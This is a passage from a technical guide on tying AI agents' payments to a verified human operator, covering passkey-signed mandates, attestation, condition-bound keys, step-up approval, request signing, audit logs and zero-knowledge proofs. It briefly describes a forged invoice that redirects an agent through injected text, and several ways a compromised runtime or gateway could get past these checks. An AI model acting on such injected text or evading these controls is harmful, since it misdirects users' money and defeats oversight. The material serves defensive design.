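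Reviewers of ordinary software can at least examine what the program does with each kind of input. Nobody can predict how a language model will handle a new invoice by reading its billions of weights. A hash of the weights shows that the model is the same one the company tested, so the test results still apply, but only to the inputs the company tried. If the forged invoice from the first section fools the model, it will also fool every attested copy.

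When the supplier and the freight company argue about a double payment, attestation evidence can show that the approved runtime was running at startup, which makes a tampered image an unlikely explanation. Once somebody finds the bug, attestation also lets the company block version 4.2 quickly by removing its measurement from the reference values. Every verifier that uses the updated list will then reject that version at its next check, on any machine and with any key.

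Sardar and colleagues warn against taking attestation as proof that an agent is under control. They say the service also has to know whether the agent's authority still fits the interaction, who is responsible for its actions and whether anyone can still intervene. The chip's report contains none of this, so at 15:10 it looks the same whether Alice is at her desk or reported her laptop stolen an hour earlier.

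## Tying the agent to a verified operator's session

Evidence about Alice has to come from her login. If it succeeds, the supplier may regard her as a "verified operator", but that phrase merges three facts:

1. Identification: somebody once established that Alice is a real person who works for the freight company, and that the company exists.
2. Authentication: Alice logged in at 13:00 today.
3. Presence or control: at 15:10 she is at her laptop, or can at least still stop the agent.

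The identification may be years old and still correct, and the login at 13:00 is a fixed past event, but Alice's presence can end in a second if she walks away or somebody takes the laptop. Presence and control also don't always occur together. From a train, Alice could cancel the agent's mandate on her phone without seeing what the agent is doing. At her desk, she might be reading email and not notice that the agent is making a payment.

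Identity proofing means checking who somebody is at enrolment, as the freight company did when it looked at Alice's passport before hiring her. x401, a protocol that the identity company Proof launched in June 2026, lets a website or API request the result of such a check from an agent. According to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*, the service can request a verified identity, an affiliation with an organisation or the authority to sign for one. The agent presents a credential and an authorization, and the service checks the issuer, the claim, the scope and the action. Proof's own credentials rely on checks at IAL2, the middle of three levels in NIST's rules for identity proofing. The article repeats the company's claims and gives no measurements. However reliable the check at enrolment is, the supplier can't use it to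 establish who is holding Alice's phone later.

### One passkey login

Passkeys provide good evidence of the login itself. A passkey is a key pair for logging in to one website. *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard known as WebAuthn, defines how browsers and websites use passkeys. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made the current version a formal Recommendation on 25 August 2026.

Alice registered her passkey when she joined the company. Her authenticator, which can be a chip in her laptop, her phone or a separate security key, generated the key pair. The login server stored the public key in her account. Today's login then goes as follows:

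1. The login server sends the browser a fresh random challenge and the domain the passkey belongs to, freight.example.
2. The browser writes a short record called the client data. It contains the type of operation, the challenge and the origin, which is the address of the page that Alice has open.
3. The browser sends a hash of this record to the authenticator, together with the domain.
4. The authenticator finds the key registered for that domain and asks Alice for a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
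5. The authenticator adds a record of its own, with a hash of the domain, a byte of flags and a counter, and signs everything.
6. The server checks the challenge, the origin, the domain hash, the flags and the signature.
7. The server opens a session and gives the browser a cookie.

```
clientData = { type: "webauthn.get", challenge: N,
               origin: "https://login.freight.example" }
authData   = SHA-256("freight.example") + flags + counter
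signature  = Sign(SK_passkey, authData + SHA-256(clientData))
```

The random challenge serves as a nonce. The domain and origin protect Alice against phishing. If she opens a fake login page at freight-login.example, her authenticator has no key for that domain, and an honest browser will not let the page claim a different domain.

The "user present" flag means that somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. The "user verified" flag means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, a password or a biometric. A server that relies on user verification must set it to "required", because under the default setting, "preferred", a login can succeed without it.

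According to W3C, user verification indicates to a website only that the same user took part each time, not who that user is. This "same user" can be several people if they share a PIN or have all enrolled fingerprints on one device. The company knows that the user is Alice because it checked her identity before it registered her passkey.

Other flags show whether the passkey can be backed up, and so possibly synced to several devices. A company that wants to tie an agent to one laptop should require a passkey that cannot leave that laptop. The counter can help detect a copied key because each copy keeps its own count. But W3C treats an unexpected value as a sign of copying, not proof, because a faulty authenticator or out-of-order messages can also cause one.

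### Signing the agent's limits with the login device

The authenticator signs whatever challenge it receives. The company can therefore use a hash of Alice's mandate as the challenge:

```
L0        = { key: PK_agent, max: 500, until: 17:00, nonce: N }
challenge = SHA-256(L0)
```

The login page shows Alice the limits, and she touches the sensor. Her signature covers the client data, which contains the hash of L0, so it also covers the limits and the agent's key.

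To check the signature, the supplier needs L0, the client data, the authenticator's record and the company's certificate for Alice's passkey (C0 from the earlier chain). The supplier should also check that the user-verified flag is on and that the origin is the freight company's login page, not the supplier's.

*Open Tabs Passkey* (2026), an Internet-Draft from June, uses a similar structure for payments on the Solana blockchain. The user's passkey authorizes a session key, which signs the individual payment vouchers, and a program on the blockchain enforces the limits. No service operator holds a key that can move the user's money.

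Other drafts focus on what the mandate contains. *AAE* (2026), from September, divides it into permitted actions, constraints such as a maximum value, and a validity period. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, adds a list of prohibitions that nobody may override later and a hash of the agent's instructions. Nelson is mainly concerned about the firm that builds and deploys the agent. If that firm changes the agent's instructions after Alice has signed, the hash no longer matches. The signed mandate must go into an append-only log before the agent starts, and the log's clock, rather than Alice's, determines whether the mandate is still valid. Nelson names WebAuthn as one way to sign. The June version is an individual draft that expires in December 2026, and Nelson offers an open-source implementation.

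However, a login signature is an awkward substitute for a signature on a document. *Passkey Signing*, a blog post from Corbado, which sells passkey products, points out that the authenticator signs a challenge inside a login structure, not the document. Alice sees the limits on a web page, but her authenticator receives only a hash. A compromised page could show 500 euros and send the hash of a mandate for 5,000. A compromised login server could also use that hash as the challenge in an ordinary login, since the signature has the type "webauthn.get" in both cases.

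A WebAuthn extension for signing documents and other data is in development. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* reports that a new version of the YubiKey security key supports a developer preview of it. The extension would give Alice a proper signature over the mandate. She would still need a trustworthy screen, because a key without a display cannot show her what she is signing.

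### Keeping the agent tied to the session

The mandate records what Alice decided when she signed it at 13:30. The company must also decide how much the agent should depend on her session after that. It can rely on a token from her login, a key that works only under certain conditions, or fresh approvals. This choice matters if Alice locks her laptop at 15:00, if the company extends her mandate so that a cloud agent can work overnight, or if somebody steals her session.

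| Method | Alice locks her laptop | The agent runs in the cloud overnight | Somebody steals her session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token from a past login | The agent continues until the token expires | The agent continues as long as the server renews the token | The thief can act as Alice until the session ends |
| Condition-bound key | An agent on the laptop stops at its next signature | The key depends on the state of the cloud machine, not on Alice's presence | A copied token fails without the key, but malware on the laptop may be able to use the key |
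| Step-up approval | Routine payments continue and risky ones wait | Risky payments wait until Alice responds | The thief cannot approve without Alice's authenticator, but can send her requests |

#### A token that records a past login

Most systems today would use a token. After Alice logs in, the server issues an ID token, which can include the login time, and the agent exchanges it for access to the supplier. Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026), in *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP*, object that such a token "reports the moment it was signed". They add that proof of possession does not solve this. Even if nobody can copy the token, Alice can still walk away from her desk after the server issues it.

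When Alice locks her laptop at 15:00, the agent's token does not change. A cloud agent can work all night if it holds a refresh token and the server keeps accepting it. This is useful when the agent should keep working, but Alice may have last logged in the previous day.

A stolen session is more serious. Malware can copy the cookie from Alice's browser, and the thief's browser will then look like hers. The thief can do whatever the session allows, which could include starting more agents. But if each mandate needs a passkey signature, the thief cannot create a new mandate with the cookie alone.

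Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) make a stolen cookie less useful. The browser receives short-lived cookies and must prove it holds a private key stored on the device to get new ones. If a cookie lasts five minutes, a thief who has copied only the cookie loses access within five minutes. According to Nguyen-Huu and colleagues, a formal request to ship DBSC won approval in February 2026. DBSC protects the browser's session but does not cancel tokens that the agent has already obtained.

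#### A key that depends on conditions

The condition-bound key described in the first section is a hardware key that works only while certain conditions hold. It can make every new proof depend on Alice's presence. For an agent on her laptop, the conditions could be that the approved software is running and that the laptop's sensors still detect her. When a condition fails, the device stops signing, so nobody has to send a revocation message. The July 2026 draft calls this "validity by presence", and the August draft applies it to OAuth.

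How quickly the agent stops after 15:00 depends on where the supplier asks for a signature:

- With DPoP, the agent signs every request, so the next request fails. However, the agent can prepare a signature at 14:59 and send it at 15:01. If the supplier accepts signatures up to two minutes old, the agent can continue for up to two minutes.
- With mutual TLS, where both ends of an encrypted connection authenticate with keys, the agent signs only when the connection opens. HTTP/2 and HTTP/3, the newer versions of the web's transfer protocol, do not allow the supplier to ask for another signature later.
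- A resumed TLS connection normally reuses a secret from the earlier one, so the agent may not need to sign at all. The August draft requires anyone who adopts the design to disable resumption, demand a new signature where the protocol allows it, or keep resumption brief.
- A bearer token needs no signature and keeps working until it expires.

The supplier cannot tell from the signature alone which conditions govern the key. The company's authorization server may have evidence of them from the key's registration and can include its assessment in the token, which the supplier then relies on. If the signature fails, the supplier cannot tell whether Alice has left, the laptop has gone offline or an attacker is trying to get in.

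When the agent runs in the cloud, signing no longer depends on Alice's presence. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues state that the conditions are those of the machine where the key is stored. The cloud machine can block signing if its software changes, but it cannot detect whether Alice is at her desk. Overnight work needs permission that she gave in advance, which the August draft recommends keeping short-lived and narrow. If the key is in a virtual security chip, somebody may also be able to restore an old snapshot of the whole machine, including a key that should have stopped working.

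The design protects well against a thief who has copied a token tied to the key, because the token does not work on another device. It protects much less well against malware on Alice's laptop while she is using it, because the conditions for using the key are then met. If those conditions concern only the laptop, they do not distinguish the payment agent from another program, so the August draft requires a separate key for each actor where this matters. The draft also notes that software evaluates the conditions, so an intruder who deceives that software could keep the key working.

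Nguyen-Huu and colleagues argue that logins and sessions become unnecessary if each use of the key proves that a verified user is present. This is plausible for an agent running on its user's machine, but much less so for one in the cloud. Their design would also stop the agent whenever its user stepped away, even if the user had started it in order to leave. The August draft, which expires in February 2027, has no threat model and no section on implementations or measurements. It also forbids treating a person's presence as approval.

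#### Fresh approval for risky actions

Step-up approval requires Alice to approve a specific action. The company could let the agent pay known invoices on its own but require her signature before it changes the supplier's bank details. The challenge she signs would contain a hash of the new account number, so an intruder could not use the approval for a different account.

embesozzi, in *Passkeys Just-in-Time Authorization for AI Agents in Action with Claude Code*, demonstrates this with Anthropic's coding agent. The agent attempts an administrative action, and a gateway decides that it needs more authorization. The workflow pauses. A small program extracts the WebAuthn challenge and asks the user for approval in the terminal, and the user signs with a passkey that cannot leave the device. The workflow resumes after the signature has passed verification. This is a demonstration of one setup,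 without figures on how reliably the gateway recognises risky actions.

If Alice locks her laptop, the agent continues to make routine payments, but the change of bank details waits for her approval. She could approve it on her phone if the company allows that. Overnight, someone would have to wake her or leave the request until morning, so the method suits rare actions. Someone who steals her session can make requests but cannot sign them, though Alice might still approve one without reading it.

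Approving a whole plan at once would interrupt the user less often. In embesozzi's *Agent Intent Authorization*, the agent lists everything it intends to read, change or delete before it starts. The user approves the list with one passkey signature, which produces a token that restricts the agent to that plan. Alice sees more than a spending limit. But an agent that must read an invoice before it knows what to do cannot list every step in advance, so it would have to ask her for another approval.

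A combination makes the most sense for the freight company. A passkey signature on the mandate sets the limits, a token tied to the agent's key makes theft harder, and step-up approval covers new payees and bank details. If Alice wants an agent on her laptop to stop when she leaves, a condition-bound key is a useful addition.

### Binding a face to the agent

When a passkey checks Alice's face, the check happens inside her authenticator and the supplier sees only one flag. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes including facial biometrics in the delegation itself. Its framework, BIND, uses an identity service that holds a record of Alice's face from enrolment and a token service that later issues the agent's credentials.

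Two photographs of Alice never produce exactly the same data, so the face cannot serve directly as a cryptographic key. BIND gets around this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can repair a limited number of errors:

```
x      = Enc(PK_token_service, agent ID + scope)
c      = Encode(x)
sketch = face_today XOR c
```

Here *face_today* is a string of bits computed from a new photograph, and XOR compares two strings bit by bit. Alice's software gives the agent the sketch, her encrypted user ID and a hash of *x*. When the agent wants to act, it presents these to the identity service, which calculates:

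```
Decode(face_enrolled XOR sketch)
  = Decode(c XOR (face_enrolled XOR face_today))
```

The last bracket contains a 1 wherever the two face strings differ. If they differ in no more than about 15% of their bits, the decoder treats the differences as errors and recovers *x*. The identity service checks the hash and forwards *x* to the token service, which decrypts the agent's ID and scope. Somebody else's face should produce too many errors for the decoder to recover *x*.

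Benjamin and colleagues tested the method with three face recognition models and three public datasets. The best result that they report came from a transformer-based model with tokens of 1,024 bits. On CFP-FF, a set of frontal photographs, it accepted 96% of genuine pairs and none of the pairs that showed different people. The same settings gave weaker results on the other two datasets:

| Dataset | Photographs | True matches | False matches |
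|---|---|---|---|
| CFP-FF | Frontal pose | 96.0% | 0% |
| LFW-a | Varied poses and lighting | 93.3% | 0.12% |
| Multi-PIE | Controlled changes of pose, expression and lighting | 89.2% | 0% |

Longer tokens made matching harder, and true matches on CFP-FF fell to 84.8% at 4,096 bits. At 1,024 bits, a code with less redundancy kept true matches at 96.4% but accepted 7.8% of false pairs.

The false-match rate of zero also doesn't rule out false matches. All the percentages for CFP-FF are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 comparisons per figure. With no false matches in 500 comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The 96% match rate means that one in 25 of Alice's genuine delegations would fail.

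A more basic weakness is that the design doesn't verify that Alice is present when the agent acts. Her software photographs her when she delegates, and the identity service compares that photograph with her enrolment record when the agent acts. If she delegates at 13:30 and the agent acts at midnight, a match shows only that her face was available at 13:30. Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless describe this as real-time authentication. A sub-agent that needs authority nobody foresaw has to go back to her for another delegation.

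The claim of non-repudiation is doubtful too. The identity service stores the face record in plaintext unless the company adds protection. In the worst case the experiments consider, an attacker also knows the user's transformation key. Everything else that goes into the sketch is public or chosen by the person who creates it, so in that case someone who copied the database could create delegations in Alice's name. The HMAC keys in the first section have the same problem, because the verifier holds the same secret as the sender. Benjamin and colleagues leave a more rigorous security analysis to future work. For now, a passkey is the better choice for the freight company, because its server needs only a public key, which cannot be used to sign anything.

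### Context diversion

The supplier may receive a valid mandate, a valid agent signature and a valid attestation, and still be wrong to combine them. *A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity* (Okutomi, 2026) calls this context diversion, where a verifier accepts genuine material for a different service, customer, agent, task or authority than it intended. Splicing two OAuth tokens and relaying attestation evidence are examples from the earlier sections.

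Okutomi's rule is that the supplier may accept an agent only if everything it has checked describes the same interaction. This includes the grant of authority, the proof of possession, the live connection, protection against replay, any required attestation and the supplier's own policy. The draft divides the comparison into seven dimensions, which would catch different mistakes in Alice's case:

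| Dimension | What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The live connection | An intruder sits between the sub-agent and the supplier |
| D1 | The attested platform, if required | The evidence is out of date |
| D2 | The attestation or proof and the connection | The evidence is genuine but comes from another connection |
| D3 | The service and customer | A grant for the supplier's test system reaches the live one |
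| D4 | The agent | A refund agent on the same machine uses the payment agent's grant |
| D5 | The task or delegation | The grant for one invoice accompanies the payment of another |
| D6 | The permissions | An agent that may pay invoices changes bank details |

The supplier has to establish what values it expects before it checks a request. Okutomi separates expected values, which come from the supplier's own policy and trusted records, from observed values, which arrive with the request. Suppose a request lists invoice 118. If the supplier copies that number and uses it as the expected value, the check will always succeed. The supplier should instead look up which invoice the grant covers and whether that invoice is open in its own books.

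The draft also separates the key that authenticates the encrypted connection, the key that signs as the agent, and the key that signs grants of authority. By default, none may substitute for another. If the freight company routes its agents through a gateway, for example, the supplier's connection ends there, so the gateway's key identifies the gateway and not the sub-agent behind it. Okutomi requires a separate set of rules for such cases.

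"Session" in the draft's title means the encrypted connection, not Alice's login. A request can satisfy all seven dimensions after she has logged out, unless the supplier's policy also requires an open login session. The company could meet that requirement by having its login server issue short-lived grants only while her session is open. The draft is an individual submission from July 2026 and expires in January 2027. It defines no message format, so two companies' systems can't use it together until somebody writes a further specification.

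### Proving who may sign for the company

The supplier's contract is with the freight company, but fingerprint authentication requires a person, so someone has to sign on the company's behalf. If the supplier has never dealt with the company, it needs evidence that the company exists, that this person works there, and that the person's role includes the authority to sign.

Verifiable legal entity identifiers (vLEIs) are one way to provide it. An ordinary legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the worldwide system of these codes. The verifiable version adds a chain of signed credentials:

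1. GLEIF signs a credential for an approved issuer.
2. The issuer checks the freight company and the people who represent it, then signs a credential containing the company's identifier.
3. With the company's authorization, the issuer signs a credential for the finance director. It contains her name, her official role and the company's identifier.
4. The company issues a role credential to Alice as a payments clerk. This is a separate type for people who do not hold an official office.

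The supplier starts with GLEIF's key, checks each signature and confirms that nobody has revoked any credential in the chain. It also checks that the company's identifier stays the same. If Alice's role credential is tied to the key that signs her mandate, the chain continues from her to the agent and the sub-agent.

A job title does not specify the limits of a person's authority. The finance director may need a second signature for payments above 10,000 euros, and Alice may have authority for only one supplier. The company has to state such rules in another signed credential or in its contract with the supplier. Public registers can help the supplier check a director's authority, but they do not list payments clerks, so for Alice the supplier has to rely on the company's own statement.

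The credential also contains no information about the software. In *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues mention vLEI-style credentials only as a way to establish authority. Bu (2026) makes the same distinction in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, stating that a valid organisational identifier does not prove that a particular live agent is acting. In the August draft, Bu asks agent protocol designers to specify who verifies each claim, how fresh the claim must be and what happens if the check fails.

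In the vLEI system, Alice's role credential depends on the company's credential, so a change of finance director does not interrupt the agent's payments. If it depended on the director's personal credential, it would stop working the day the director left. When Alice leaves, the company has to revoke her role credential, and the supplier has to check for that revocation before it accepts another mandate from her.

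## Checking the whole chain for a single action

By 15:10 the supplier may have a valid delegation chain, evidence about the sub-agent's runtime and a mandate that Alice signed with her passkey. All of these existed before the payment of invoice 118, and none of them refers to it. To connect them to the payment, the sub-agent must sign the request with the key named in these credentials.

### What a signature on a request covers

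One common method is DPoP, the OAuth extension that NIST recommends against token theft. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define it in an IETF standard, RFC 9449. The authorization server puts a hash of the sub-agent's public key in the access token. With each request, the sub-agent then sends the token and a short signed proof:

```
header  = { typ: "dpop+jwt", alg: "ES256", jwk: PK_sub }
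payload = { jti: random identifier,
            htm: "POST",
            htu: "https://api.supplier.example/payments",
            iat: 15:10:04,
            ath: SHA-256(access token) }

signed with SK_sub
```

The supplier verifies the signature with the key in the header and checks that the token is bound to the same key. It also compares the method ("htm"), the address ("htu") and the token's hash ("ath") with the request, and rejects the proof if its creation time ("iat") is too long ago. If the sub-agent uses one key for several tokens, checking the hash prevents somebody who captured a proof made for Alice's token from sending it with Bob's token.

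The proof does not cover the request body, which normally contains the amount and the invoice number. It also leaves out everything after a question mark in the address, so "/payments?amount=120" and "/payments?amount=1200" count as the same address. Fett and colleagues excluded these parts deliberately because whole HTTP messages are hard to put into a standard form for signing, and they rely on TLS to protect those parts. TLS keeps strangers on the network from changing the amount, but a compromised gateway that decrypts the supplier's traffic could change 120 to 1,200 and the proof would remain valid. An attacker who copies both the token and the proof could also resend them with a different body while the proof is still recent. The supplier can prevent this by storing each proof's identifier ("jti") and refusing repeats, although several servers behind one address may not share such a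 list.

The sender chooses each proof's creation time, so proofs can be dated in the future. In an example from the standard, a bank employee generates such proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on a machine that doesn't have the key. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that whoever sends it has the key. The supplier can prevent this by requiring a recent nonce in each proof. These protections depend on the supplier's software, and a service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token.

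Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, describe a more flexible method, RFC 9421, in which the sender signs selected components of a message. For the payment, the sub-agent could select these:

```
"@method"         POST
"@target-uri"     https://api.supplier.example/payments
"authorization"   the access token
"content-digest"  SHA-256({ invoice: 118, amount: 120 })
```

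The signature covers the body through its digest, so the gateway can no longer change the amount unnoticed, as long as the payment system checks the signature and recomputes the digest. The standard lets senders leave parts of a message unsigned because programs along the way may change them. Any unsigned part is unprotected, so the supplier has to state which parts must be signed and reject a signature that covers only the method and the address.

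### Letting the runtime name the destination

Neither method prevents the sub-agent from signing a request to the wrong service. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design that addresses this problem and combines most of the links from the earlier sections. The November 2026 paper is by an independent researcher who has not built a full version. Its security analysis is informal and it includes no measurements, so the design described below is still a plan.

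The Agent Authenticator is a signing program that runs with its own privileges, separately from the agent. It keeps the keys in secure hardware, checks the mandate and decides whether to sign. Ganesan treats the model's process and every program it starts as untrusted. The runtime sits between the model's process and the Authenticator, and still opens the connections but no longer handles the keys.

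The central rule, taken from passkeys, is that the runtime reads the service's address from the live TLS connection, as a browser would, so the model cannot choose which address the signature covers. If text in a forged invoice causes the model to send the payment to api-supplier.example, the runtime passes that address to the signing program, which has no key for it and so cannot sign the request. The model still sets the request's contents, including the invoice number and the amount, so the rule does not prevent a wrong payment to the right service.

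The design uses four kinds of key, none of which the model's process can read:

| Key | Where it is | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | Alice's passkey device | Signs mandates and approvals of single actions | Long |
| Identity key | Secure hardware on the agent's machine | Identifies the signing program | As long as the device or cloud environment exists |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, with one key per agent and service | Signs requests to that service | Until the mandate ends, or one task in the cloud |
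| Evidence key | The same hardware | Signs the record of actions | Replaced at intervals |

PK_sub is an agent credential key in this scheme. The supplier can use it to recognise the sub-agent, but it is of no use at the freight company's bank.

Services would also need some way to judge how well a machine protects its keys. Instead of making each one learn every chip manufacturer's format, Ganesan sorts the evidence into four assurance levels:

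- AL0: the key is in ordinary software.
- AL1: the key is in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only an identity from its cloud platform.
- AL2: the key is in dedicated hardware such as a TPM, but the agent's software has no such protection.
- AL3: the key and the agent's code are both in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware has measured the runtime.

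A supplier can then write a rule such as "changes of bank details require AL2 and human approval". However, AL3 covers machines with AMD, Intel, Amazon and Arm technology alike, so a supplier that wanted to refuse certain chips after the physical attacks on enclaves could not tell from the level alone which chip produced the evidence. Ganesan hides the chip type for privacy, since detailed hardware evidence lets services recognise the same machine.

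### The payment, check by check

Suppose the sub-agent runs in the isolated virtual machine described in the section on attestation. That machine qualifies for AL3, and Alice's mandate requires at least AL2. The mandate specifies the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the expiry time and whether the agent may delegate. If the agent may delegate, the sub-agent gets a child mandate, which must follow the usual attenuation rules and cannot lower the required assurance level.

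Ganesan doesn't specify who signs the child mandate. If Alice has to sign it, she must be available at 15:05, when the agent hands over the payment. We assume here that the agent's own key may sign it.

At 15:05 the supplier sends a nonce. The signing program creates PK_sub and returns the child mandate with attestation evidence that includes the nonce. The supplier verifies both and stores PK_sub under Alice's customer account as a separate credential, which it can cancel without affecting the others. The chain begins at that account, so the supplier still needs one of the earlier credentials, or its contract with the company, to know that Alice may spend the company's money.

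At 15:10 the payment proceeds as follows:

1. The sub-agent's model puts out a tool call to pay invoice 118.
2. The runtime connects to the supplier, which issues a challenge.
3. The signing program checks that the mandate permits this service and action and has not expired, and that the machine still meets the required level.
4. It signs a structure called AgentData:

```
AgentData = {
  service:    "api.supplier.example",           from the runtime
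  origin:     "https://api.supplier.example",   from the runtime
  challenge:  N,
  credential: the sub-agent's credential,
  mandate:    SHA-256(child mandate),
  assurance:  AL3,
  counter:    1,
  action:     pay invoice 118, 120 euros,
  mb: yes,    ha: no
}                                       signed with SK_sub
```

The flag "mb" means the action is within the mandate, and "ha" means a human approved this particular action. If Alice had required fresh approval for payments over 100 euros, the signing program would have sent a summary to her phone. Her passkey would then have signed a hash of the AgentData.

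The supplier makes nine checks in a fixed order:

| Check | This payment | A request that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it | Registered at 15:05 | The company cancelled the sub-agent at 15:08 |
| 2. The service and origin are the supplier's own | Both match | A signature made for another service |
| 3. The challenge is fresh and unused | Issued seconds ago | A copy of an earlier payment |
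| 4. The signature is valid | PK_sub verifies it | Somebody changed 120 to 1,200 after signing |
| 5. The counter has gone up | From 0 to 1 | Two copies of the key that count separately |
| 6. The mandate matches the registered one and is in force | It expires at 15:30 | The same request at 15:31 |
| 7. The mandate permits the action | 120 euros is the limit | A payment of 130 euros |
| 8. The assurance level is high enough | AL3, with AL2 required | A key in ordinary software |
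| 9. A human approved the action, if required | Not required | New bank details without Alice's signature |

It makes sense for the supplier to check the signature and the challenge before the counter, because it revokes the credential if the counter fails to rise. If it checked the counter first, anyone could get the sub-agent cut off by sending a forged request with a low number or resending an old request. In this order, a forged request fails the signature check and an old one fails the challenge check, so neither reaches the counter.

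However, the counter could cause a supplier to revoke a valid credential when an agent works quickly. If the sub-agent sends requests 7 and 8 at the same moment and 8 arrives first, the supplier will see the counter go down and revoke the credential. W3C treats an unexpected passkey counter only as a sign of copying, and an agent's supplier would have even more reason to be cautious about revoking.

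After the nine checks, the supplier issues a short-lived access token for PK_sub, and the sub-agent sends the payment request with that token and a DPoP proof. AgentData contains the amount, but the DPoP proof does not cover the body of the payment request, so an intruder who controls the runtime could obtain a token for 120 euros and then send a request for 1,200. The supplier should therefore write the approved invoice and amount into the token and compare them with the payment request. An HTTP message signature cannot replace this comparison, because it would only protect the body from changes after signing, and the intruder could sign the larger amount.

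### A record that is hard to edit afterwards

The signing program handles every request that needs a credential, and so it can keep a log without monitoring the whole operating system. Each time it signs or refuses, it writes down the agent, the mandate, the action, the target and the outcome. The evidence key signs the entry, which also includes a hash of the previous one:

```
r41 = { agent, mandate, action, target, outcome,
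        previous: H(r40) }          signed with SK_evidence
```

Every signed request also carries the latest hash in this chain. If an administrator at the freight company later deletes entry 38, every hash after it changes and no longer matches the one the supplier received with its payment. The signing program also periodically registers hashes with an outside transparency service, which returns a receipt. A new evidence key doesn't reveal the one it replaced, so a thief who steals today's key can't forge last month's entries.

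These records would help resolve a dispute over whether the sub-agent asked to pay invoice 118, but not over whether the supplier carried out the payment, because the outcome in the log is the signing program's decision. The log may also contain actions that need no credential, such as file edits, but these entries come from the agent's own runtime, and Ganesan labels them as such. An administrator can stop the signing program altogether. Signed messages sent at regular intervals would reveal the interruption but not prevent it.

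### Proving which program ran

In Ganesan's design, the supplier trusts a chip's report of which software started. In *Binding Agent ID* (December 2025), Lin, Zhang and colleagues want a mathematical proof of what the software did after it started. Their system, BAID, identifies an agent by a hash-like commitment to its program code. The owner registers this commitment on the Ethereum blockchain, together with a hash of the agent's configuration.

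The program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which produces an output and a proof π of how it arrived there. For a program *P* with public input *x*, secret input *w* and output *y*, the proof establishes that

```
P(x, w) = y   and   Commit(P) = C_P
```

where *C_P* is the registered commitment. An intruder who has stolen the agent's signing key but runs a different program cannot produce a valid proof for *C_P*.

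An agent's task usually takes several turns, each with a message to the model, a reply and perhaps a tool call. The zkVM checks the previous proof while it creates the next one to prevent anyone from leaving out or rearranging turns, so the supplier only has to verify the last proof. The first two steps of the sequence compare the operator's face with a stored template and the agent's configuration with the registered hash.

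Lin and colleagues built a prototype and measured it on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Step | Running the program | Creating the proof | Size of proof | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
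| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The program ran for 73 milliseconds in total, but generating the proofs took 162 seconds. Since each proof contains the one before it, a single agent cannot create them in parallel. The paper's appendix states a constant proof size of 150 to 250 KB, but the measured proofs grew by about 250 KB at each step. At these rates, a task with 20 turns would need over 13 minutes of proving and end with a proof of roughly 5.5 MB. This might be tolerable for one large purchase, but there are better options for a sub-agent that has 25 minutes to pay a 120-euro invoice.

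The proof of the operator's face also doesn't establish that the operator was present. It shows only that the prover knew two sufficiently similar sets of facial data, one of which is supposed to come from the camera. Whoever controls the machine already has the stored template and could enter it twice, producing a valid proof with nobody in front of the camera.

A similar problem affects the model's replies. BAID checks a recording of the TLS connection inside the zkVM to prove that a reply came from, say, OpenAI's server. But both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect the data, so a dishonest runtime can write its own reply and encrypt it with a valid check code. The check as described would not stop this, although Lin and colleagues include a malicious runtime in their threat model and claim that it could not forge the recording. Other systems of this type involve a third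 party in the connection so that the client never has sole control of the keys or the recording. Even with that fix, the proof would show which server answered, but not which model it ran or whether the reply was sensible.

### Proving that a request fits a rule

A much smaller proof is enough if the supplier only wants to know whether a request fits the company's policy. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, a July 2026 preprint published in a journal in September, includes a prototype of such a proof. The prover shows that it knows the secret behind the agent's public identifier, that its plan has a certain hash, and that the plan and some private data satisfy a rule. The freight company could prove that a payment was within Alice's limit without telling the supplier the limit.

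In 20 runs on a desktop computer, creating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 309, both including program startup. The proof was 805 bytes long. Creating it was about 100 times faster than proving one turn in BAID, but the proof covers only a small fixed rule and nothing about how the agent arrived at its plan. The prototype checks whole plans, not separate actions and resources. The proof does not yet cover the circumstances of the request or an explicit policy version. Nobody has independently audited the circuit (the encoded rule), and the paper includes no test with a chain of delegations.

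The paper states its main limit as a formula, where ⇏ means "does not imply":

```
VerifyAuth(request, π) = 1   ⇏   executed request = authorized request
```

An agent could prove that paying 120 euros is allowed and then do something else. The paper suggests attestation or verifiable receipts to close this gap. Alice's payment needs only a simpler check, because the supplier's own API makes the charge and can compare the amount with the one in the proof. The problem is harder when a gateway approves an action that the agent then performs somewhere else.

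### What key binding would have done against Nx and Shai-Hulud

Most agent tools have no protection of this kind. Ganesan cites a 2025 Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect models to outside tools. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Ganesan also cites the security firm GitGuardian, which counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

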